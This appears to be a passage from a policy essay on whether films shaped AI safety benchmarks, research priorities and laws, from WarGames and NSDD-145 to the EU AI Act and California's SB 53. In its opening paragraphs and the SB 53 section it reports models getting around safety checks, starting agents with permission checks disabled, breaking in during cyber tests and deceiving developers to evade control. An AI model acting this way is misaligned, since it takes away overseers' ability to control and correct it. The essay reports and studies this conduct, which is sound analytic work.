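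Both companies also changed their approach because of real events, which are enough to explain the changes without fiction. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI introduced alignment tests that can block a model even from internal use. Anthropic had estimated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "very low" but raised the estimate to "low", citing the recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

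The behavior these tests look for does occur, though rarely and for different reasons than in films. When Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found the model getting around safety checks, or starting other agents with permission checks turned off, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. In these cases, the model was trying to complete the user's task and showed no independent goal.

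Developers' safety frameworks, which set out the severe risks each developer will watch for, come closest to a list of film plots. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most focus on weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour, and only a minority cover large-scale discrimination or the sexual exploitation of children.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that developers typically monitor two to four areas and rarely explain what they leave out. OpenAI and Meta did publish their criteria, which require a risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. These criteria tend to select risks that resemble film plots. An AI that escapes and launches a cyberattack qualifies easily, but a hiring tool that turns away good applicants for ten years does not, because the harm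 is old and gradual. Christiano's slow scenario, in which institutions lose control over many years, might not qualify either. An engineer could therefore miss it by following sensible-looking criteria, without being influenced by fiction.

### Research and audits of products in use

Testing before release is only part of safety work. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined 9,439 generative AI papers that five leading companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. They classed 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research. They also searched titles and abstracts for words related to risky uses, such as "hospital", "phishing" and "persuasion".

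Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with such subjects, compared with 6% of the universities'. Strauss and colleagues divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, which gave the companies about nine papers on medicine, eight on misinformation and six on behavioural risks such as flattery and persuasion. None of the behavioural papers covered addiction or relationships with chatbots.

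The gap in research on these risky uses is probably real, but smaller than the 4% figure suggests. That figure is a share of all the companies' generative AI papers, including those that simply make models better. Safety and reliability papers of every kind made up only 16%. The companies published about 67 papers on these risky uses and roughly 240 on safety and reliability, with some overlap. The search would also miss a paper about patients that never mentioned hospitals or clinicians.

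Outsiders do most of the checking after a model is released. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) looked at 248 sources that reported evaluations of released models. Of these, 211 came entirely from third parties and only 17 entirely from the developers. But outside researchers seldom see the records developers have of how people use their products.

An audit may be defined so narrowly that neither films nor the auditor's own imagination can influence what it checks. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since 2023, requires employers who use automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 30% of the men who apply and 24% of the women, the women's "impact ratio" is 24/30, or 0.8. The law does not require the auditor to check whether the people selected are good at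 the job. A useless tool that picked applicants at random would score close to a perfect 1. Raji and colleagues criticised debates about AI for also neglecting whether the tools work.

Some auditors may seem preoccupied with film plots, but outside testers of the most capable models have quite different concerns. METR, for example, tested Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research.

### Comparing tests with incidents

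The table below compares each category's share of benchmark questions (from Prandi and colleagues) with its share of recorded incidents (from the MIT AI Incident Tracker's June 2026 counts), on the assumption that tests should follow harm. For malicious use, it adds up the questions labelled as testing harmful use, law-breaking, manipulation, hacking and weapons. This share is a maximum because some questions may have more than one of these labels.

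| Type of harm | Share of benchmark questions | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| False information | 54% | 13% |
| Discrimination | 29% | 16% |
| Malicious use | 2% | 38% |

At face value, the benchmarks have about four times as many questions on false information as they should, and a nineteenth as many on malicious use. The benchmark and incident categories match only loosely, since the incidents under discrimination include toxic content and many fraud cases involve no chatbot. Even with better categories, though, the mismatch wouldn't prove a mistake.

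Test questions cannot prevent every kind of harm. The voice-changing software in the Taiwanese romance scam worked as intended, and a bank that delays suspicious transfers might protect people better than any benchmark. Good tests can also look like a waste of time because they prevent incidents. If developers test thoroughly whether a model will help with nerve agents and fix what they find, there may be no incidents of that kind on record. Some rare failures may also deserve extra tests because they would do so much damage.

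In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), Yu, Engelmann and colleagues propose a way to bring frequency into test results. They multiply the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 84.8% of requests for sexual content. In a collection of real chats, these made up 0.05% and 5.93% of requests. The formula gives

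self-harm: (1 − 0.978) × 0.0005 = 0.000011, or 11 per million requests

sexual content: (1 − 0.848) × 0.0593 = 0.0090, or about 9,000 per million

The refusal rates look fairly similar, but the model would answer about 800 times as many requests of the second kind. (The paper gives about 1,200 per million for sexual content, which does not follow from its formula.) A developer who ranked risks this way would put self-harm far down the list, although one bad answer there could contribute to a death. The calculation also needs a measure of severity, but only 36 of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed distinguish between degrees of harm.

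Rare failures also take more tests to find, however severe they are. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure at least once, a team needs about 3/*p* independent runs, where *p* is the chance of failure in each run. A failure that happens once in 100 runs therefore takes about 300 runs. Anthropic found break-ins in about one of every 23,500 cybersecurity test runs, and a team would need about 70,000 runs to have the same chance of seeing a failure that rare. A team that divided its tests in proportion to past incidents would run the fewest tests for the rarest failures, even though those take the most tests to find.

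### Why some risks get more tests

Ease of measurement explains much of the pattern in public benchmarks. Of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 170 test for known risks in predetermined ways and only two look for entirely unforeseen behaviour. Yu and colleagues point out that designers mostly rely on fixed prompts because these are easy to score. The November suite on loss of control shows the same effect, with 1,000 questions on whether a model prefers power but only 35 tasks on whether it can copy itself, which require the model to act. Convenience can therefore produce too many film-like tests as well as too few, since asking a model whether it wants power is easy.

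The age of a test also affects what it covers. Prandi and colleagues suggest that researchers worried about bias and falsehood long before highly autonomous models existed. MMLU and BBQ both predate ChatGPT. A test of whether a model would hide from its overseers would have been of little use when models could do hardly anything except produce text.

The law may now be keeping developers' testing priorities in place, but it cannot have created them, because developers began publishing their frameworks in 2023 and the EU code dates from July 2025. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the code requires developers of the most capable models to assess at least four specified risks, including loss of control. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) adds that the code hardly mentions fundamental rights. The code therefore gives developers who sign it a strong reason to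 test for loss of control, just as Local Law 144 gives employers in New York a reason to pay for bias audits.

Strauss and colleagues blame commercial pressure for much of the gap in research on products in use. A company that published a study showing its chatbot to be addictive would help the people who sue it. This plausibly explains the lack of papers on addiction, but not why Anthropic would publish 49 pages on how its own model might deceive people. A cynical explanation would be that warnings about a model's power also advertise it.

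They also blame an "x-risk" ideology, meaning a focus on unlikely but catastrophic future events. If they are right, ideas about AI pulled research away from everyday harms, much as critics of fiction suspect. However, the influences they name are the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, not film-makers. They infer this influence from the field's history and did not test it. The same shift could have come from companies studying the models they were about to sell.

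Engineers may also avoid tests that sound like science fiction. That would explain the zero coverage of self-replication and collusion, but so would the age of the benchmarks or the difficulty of measuring these behaviors. One company, Cohere, explicitly rejects autonomy and self-replication as risks to cover in its framework. It also rejects radiological and nuclear risks, which don't sound like science fiction, so embarrassment about the genre is an unlikely reason.

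Counts of finished tests can't reveal this kind of reluctance, because they leave out tests that people were too embarrassed to propose. To detect it, researchers could ask safety teams to rank ten proposed tests for funding, with one test titled "Will the model escape?" for half the teams and "Unauthorised copying of model files" for the other half. If the test won more support under the dull title, the teams would be marking down a risk for sounding like a film. Critics of fiction would have their first direct evidence that safety teams favour risks that sound like fiction if the dramatic title won more support.

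## How films have entered law and policy

For a few government decisions, we know which film the people in charge had seen beforehand, and sometimes the date they saw it, but nobody has recorded which films an AI safety team watched before choosing its tests. The government cases let us ask whether the film changed the decision and whether the resulting rule fitted the real problem. Officials have often worked on a subject for months or years before they act, so a film they saw before a decision may not have caused it.

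### Reagan's question

The best-documented case is *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, by the journalist Kaplan (2016), reconstructs the episode from interviews and documents in the Reagan Library. President Ronald Reagan watched the film at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. The following Wednesday, at a White House meeting about nuclear arms talks, he described the plot to his advisers and 16 members of Congress and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" A week later, Vessey told him that the problem was much worse than he thought.

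Reagan's question led to a series of memos and studies. Fifteen months later, he signed NSDD-145, a classified directive on the security of computers and telecommunications. It warned that hostile foreign powers were already breaking into such systems extensively, and that terrorists and criminals could too. The film's intruder is a schoolboy looking for video games, so the officials who wrote the directive had not copied their threat model from it.

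They could answer Reagan quickly because a few specialists had worried about the problem for more than a decade. In 1967 Willis Ware, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, warned that anyone with the right skills could get into a computer network and steal secret files. Donald Latham, the Pentagon official who prepared Vessey's answer, was a friend of Ware's and a former analyst at the National Security Agency (NSA). Latham knew that the NSA had long been breaking into Soviet and Chinese systems and concluded that those countries could someday do the same to the United States.

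Ware had also advised the screenwriters of *WarGames*, who doubted that the military would leave such an important computer open to telephone calls. He had helped design software for the real computer, and he told them that some officers left a line open so that they could work from home at weekends. The weakness in the film was real, although the teenager who exploits it and the talking computer were invented. The idea passed from an engineer to a film and then to a president, who had other experts check it.

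According to Kaplan, the screening brought Ware's concerns to the attention of senior policymakers for the first time, 16 years after his warning. This is the strongest case for fiction as a useful alarm. The film helped because Reagan asked whether its plot was possible rather than assuming it was.

NSDD-145 diagnosed the problem better than it addressed it. The directive put the NSA in charge of securing the whole country's computers, including those of businesses and private citizens, although the law barred the agency from spying on Americans. Representative Jack Brooks objected, and Congress passed a law overriding the directive. WarGames probably didn't cause this mistake, because Latham, the directive's main author, was a former NSA analyst and might well have thought of giving the agency this role without the film.

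### The teenager and the bank clerk

Journalists asked the same question as Reagan. *Is this a game, or is it real?*, an essay on the film, cites the media scholar Stephanie Schulte's finding that every major American news organisation asked officials whether the plot could happen. Schulte, who studied the reaction in a 2008 article on the "WarGames scenario", called it a "media panic". In a passage quoted in This Cage Is Worms' *Meryl Alper on Citations and Elision* (2016), she points out that few Americans used modems in the early 1980s, so most learned about the internet from popular culture and the news before they had used it. Lawmakers were probably in much the same position. A film is likely to influence such people more than it influences engineers who work with the technology every day.

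Congress held hearings that autumn. The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Computer and Communications Security and Privacy* (1984) reports that a subcommittee watched a clip from *WarGames*. The subcommittee's first witness was Neal Patrick, a 17-year-old member of the 414s, a group of young Wisconsin hackers. The group had broken into several computers, including one at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where they created an account called "Joshua" after the password in the film.

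Despite the clip and the teenager, the subcommittee concluded that the greatest threat came from authorised users. Ware testified that they had committed most of the crimes in a large collection of cases at SRI International, a research institute. Donn Parker of SRI listed some of the largest computer crimes, including a $21.3 million bank embezzlement and a $67 million inventory fraud. The deadliest case on his list was an airliner crash that killed 257 people, which he blamed on negligence in programming a navigation computer.

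*Computer Crime* (1986), a chapter in a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), agreed that insiders were a far greater risk and called the significance of teenage hackers "overblown". It describes a government study of 46 people who committed computer-related fraud in federal programmes. Most were insiders, typically young and well regarded by their employers. A separate survey of banks and insurance companies found that clerks committed most of the smaller frauds, and managers or supervisors most of the larger ones.

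The evidence on insiders had some of the same gaps as today's AI incident databases. Parker said that most of SRI's 1,100 cases had been discovered by accident, and the FBI had no agreed definition of computer crime. A foreign spy who copied files and left no trace would not have appeared in any collection of cases. The records are therefore good evidence that teenagers were not the main danger, but weaker evidence about outsiders in general.

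### The computer crime laws

The United States passed its first federal computer crime law in 1984 and expanded it in 1986 with the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. *Cybercrime and the Law* (Berris, 2023), a guide for Congress, says that many accounts of the law's history begin with the film *WarGames*, but it also traces congressional interest to the 1970s. Senator Abraham Ribicoff introduced a computer crime bill in 1977, and the House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Computer Systems Protection Act* (1984) records a hearing on a later version in September 1982, more than eight months before *WarGames* opened.

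The film may still have affected the timing. Congress considered at least ten measures on computer crime in 1983 and 1984, and the OTA attributes part of this interest to media reports about hackers. The House report on the 1984 bill mentions *WarGames* in explaining the need for a new law. It includes a statement from a representative of Telenet, a network company, that the film realistically showed how a personal computer could dial into other machines. The film was accurate on this point because the screenwriters had learned the technique from a hacker.

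Later accounts sometimes make the link more direct than it was. According to Hack Curio, a website about hacking, legislators screened the film while developing the 1986 Act. The clip in the congressional record was part of a science subcommittee's 1983 hearings on computer security, but the judiciary committees handled the criminal law.

#### A law against trespass

The 1984 law does resemble the film in its focus on breaking in. It prohibited unauthorised access to classified information, financial records and government computers. Ribicoff's bill had also covered people who entered fraudulent records or used a computer to steal money, which is closer to what the insiders in Parker's files did. Congress considered provisions against computer crimes in private business that involved at least $5,000, but negotiators removed them.

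The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986* (1986) explained a new offence of trespassing in federal computers. The committee meant the offence to protect the government against "outsiders" and deliberately excluded employees who looked at files in their own department without permission. A critic could conclude that Congress wrote the law with the teenage hacker of Hollywood films in mind, even though it knew insiders did the most harm.

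But the committee had other reasons, including that it thought managers, not prosecutors, should deal with an employee who briefly looked at the wrong file. Two senators were also worried that the existing law threatened whistleblowers. The 1986 Act still covered some insiders, because it created a separate offence of computer fraud that included people who exceeded their authorised access.

Existing law may also cover the largest source of harm better than it covers smaller ones. A clerk who stole money with a computer was already guilty of theft or embezzlement. The OTA found that some state prosecutors preferred these older laws because the penalties were heavier. It was harder to charge a stranger who dialled into a hospital's records and took nothing. The 414s had done roughly this at the Memorial Sloan-Kettering Cancer Center in New York. According to the Senate committee, they reached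 the radiation treatment records of 6,000 past and present patients and could have altered the doses.

Suppose insiders cause $90 million of losses a year and outsiders cause $10 million. If existing laws cover 95% of the insiders' crimes but only 10% of the outsiders', they leave $4.5 million of insider losses and $9 million of outsider losses uncovered. Congress would then be right to write the new law for outsiders, even though insiders do nine times as much damage.

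An engineer has to prevent the harm, not just punish it, so the same reasoning doesn't apply. An organisation that prepared only for hackers would have left its accounts unprotected from its own clerks. Even against hackers, the film was a poor guide to priorities if it made people think of brilliant teenagers. The 414s got into Los Alamos because staff had not changed a password printed in the manufacturer's manual. Patrick told the subcommittee that common sense would have stopped most such break-ins, without "million-dollar security measures".

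The emphasis on trespass has had lasting effects. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer in Georgia had accepted money to look up a number plate in a database he was allowed to use. The Supreme Court ruled that he had not broken the Act, because he was entitled to access the information he misused. The ruling protects employees from prosecution for minor misuse of a work computer, but it also shows that a law against breaking in is poorly suited to dealing with corrupt insiders.

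### Biden and the Entity

In 2023 President Joe Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, also at Camp David. The villain is the Entity, an AI that turns on its creators and sinks a submarine. On 30 October, Biden signed an executive order on AI. Fortune (2023) wrote that the film "helped inspire" him to sign it. The Military.com headline *Biden Got Freaked Out About AI and National Security* (2023) suggests an even stronger effect.

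Both articles rely on a remark that Bruce Reed, the deputy White House chief of staff, made to the Associated Press. Reed, who had watched the film with Biden, said that if the president hadn't already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about". The remark shows that the film made an impression, but not that it led to the order. Biden was already worried about fake images of himself and cloned voices. The Independent reports that he had met his science advisers twice to discuss AI and had raised it at two cabinet meetings. Seven AI companies had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in July, the month the film came out.

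Reagan's case is much stronger because Kaplan traces the president's question through an official answer and a series of studies to a directive. Nobody has published similar evidence linking a film to Biden's order, and the order's contents don't show a link. *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) describes it as a demand that agencies and the technology industry quickly develop rules on safety and security. The order required leading developers to share their safety test results with the government, which might help with a dangerous model of any kind. It also covered discrimination, privacy and the labelling of AI-generated content, which play little part in the rebellion plot.

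An official who used the Entity as a threat model would probably have started with military AI, but the order mostly left that subject to a separate memorandum. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Frankenstein in Parliament, killer robots at the United Nations

The European Parliament's resolution of February 2017 on civil law rules for robotics begins with Frankenstein's monster, the myth of Pygmalion, the golem of Prague and Capek's robots. Parliament also mentioned Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, but said that they have to apply to the people who design, make and operate robots, because nobody can convert the laws into machine code. This is a more careful use of Asimov than proposing to program the laws into a robot.

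Most of the resolution concerns practical subjects, such as driverless cars, care robots, drones and compensation for accidents. The controversial part asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", legally responsible for damage they caused. In a 2018 open letter, more than 150 experts objected that the idea overestimated what robots could do. They blamed, among other things, a perception of robots "distorted by Science-Fiction".

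They may have been right, but the literary references don't prove it. Lawyers already treat companies as legal persons, which could have suggested the idea to someone who had never read a novel about robots. The proposal also failed. The AI Act does not make machines legal persons, and the EU's revised law on defective products, adopted in 2024, covers software and holds manufacturers and other businesses liable. If fiction did distort the Parliament's thinking, later lawmaking corrected the error.

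Campaigners can also use a familiar story deliberately. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which began in 2013, wants an international treaty on weapons that select and attack targets without human control. For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), Charli Carpenter interviewed the campaign's leading advocates and attended its events. Earlier scholars had often asserted that popular culture affects global policy but had rarely checked this by observing the people involved. Carpenter treats science fiction as part of the shared language in which people discuss these weapons, which makes it hard to isolate as a cause.

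The campaign's name recalls the rebellion plot, but its main arguments do not depend on one. Campaigners worry that a machine may mistake a civilian for a soldier, and that nobody will be accountable afterwards. Both problems can arise with an obedient weapon. The name may not win much support, since it made no significant difference in the survey experiment Carpenter later ran with Kevin Young.

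### What current AI rules cover

Laws are more reliable evidence of what governments prioritise than speeches and anecdotes, because they specify which harms companies have to address. The table compares two European and two Californian examples with the plots of well-known films.

| Rule | Main subject | Resemblance to films |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk list | AI used in hiring, education, credit, public benefits, policing, migration, courts and infrastructure | Slight |
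| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control | Strong for loss of control |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risks from the most advanced models | Strong in part |
| California's SB 243 | Companion chatbots, especially their effects on children and suicidal users | Closer to *Her* than to *The Terminator* |

#### The European Union

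The high-risk list matches the record of failures well. It would cover many systems like the one in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, where biased risk scores contributed to the harm. The Act also bans some uses completely, including systems that predict from profiling alone whether someone will commit a crime. This ban resembles the plot of *Minority Report* (2002), in which police arrest people for murders they have not yet committed. But the resemblance doesn't show that the ban came from the film, because police forces have used real software to predict crime.

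The fines also show that EU lawmakers did not rank risks like those in films first. A company can be fined up to 7% of its worldwide annual turnover for a prohibited use, but only up to 3% for breaking the rules on general-purpose models, including the duty to assess severe risks such as loss of control.

The timetable, however, puts loss of control first. The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the rules for the high-risk list were due a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules to as late as December 2027. Under that proposal, developers of the most capable models would have to assess loss of control more than two years before the makers of hiring tools had to meet the high-risk rules. The Commission said it proposed the delay because the technical standards companies needed were not ready, which suggests that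 the longer gap does not reflect the influence of *The Terminator*.

#### California

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, comes closer to a film plot. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model will evade its developer's control. Developers must also report incidents in which a model deceives them to get around their controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Models have since shown versions of this behaviour, so it is reasonable for the law to cover it.

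The law's very high threshold for a catastrophe is more questionable. It fits the climax of a film better than the smaller failures that might come first, and under it OpenAI had no duty to report the attack on Hugging Face. Engineers would want to know about such near misses because they can reveal a fault before anyone dies. But legislators may have chosen a high threshold to limit the burden on companies, and we cannot tell from the law's text alone whether they also had a film in mind.

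The same legislature passed SB 243 within weeks of SB 53. SB 243 requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind children regularly that they are talking to a machine. Concern about catastrophe did not prevent California from regulating an everyday harm.

### Enforcement and new bills in 2026

American authorities have recently focused much of their effort on harm to customers. Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, after Florida sued in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe when the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for younger users.

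The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in the same month that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the agency was looking into possible violations of consumer law. The FTC reportedly asked for documents about both safety incidents and privacy, so one investigation may cover ordinary harms as well as harms more like those in films.

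The FTC could do this without a new AI law because it already had the power to investigate unfair or deceptive practices. A count of new AI laws therefore understates how much governments do about ordinary harms. Fraud, discrimination and unsafe products were illegal long before chatbots, but no older law specified what a company must do if its model escaped. New laws may concentrate on film-like risks because existing law covered them least, which is also why the 1984 law concentrated on hackers.

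The clearest attempt to legislate against a film-like danger is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would prohibit both AI that far surpasses people and AI with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause the development of advanced AI. It came two months after the attack on Hugging Face, so its supporters could cite a recent real event rather than a fictional example such as Skynet.

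Whether the bill covers the right systems depends on its definitions. An article in Reason (2026), a libertarian magazine, argues that the ban would outlaw some of today's AI. If that is correct, the bill shares a fault with NSDD-145, which also responded to a plausible danger with a rule that covered far too much. Legislators can check for this by applying the definition to systems already in use, and the check works equally well whether the idea for the bill came from a film, an incident report or a laboratory.
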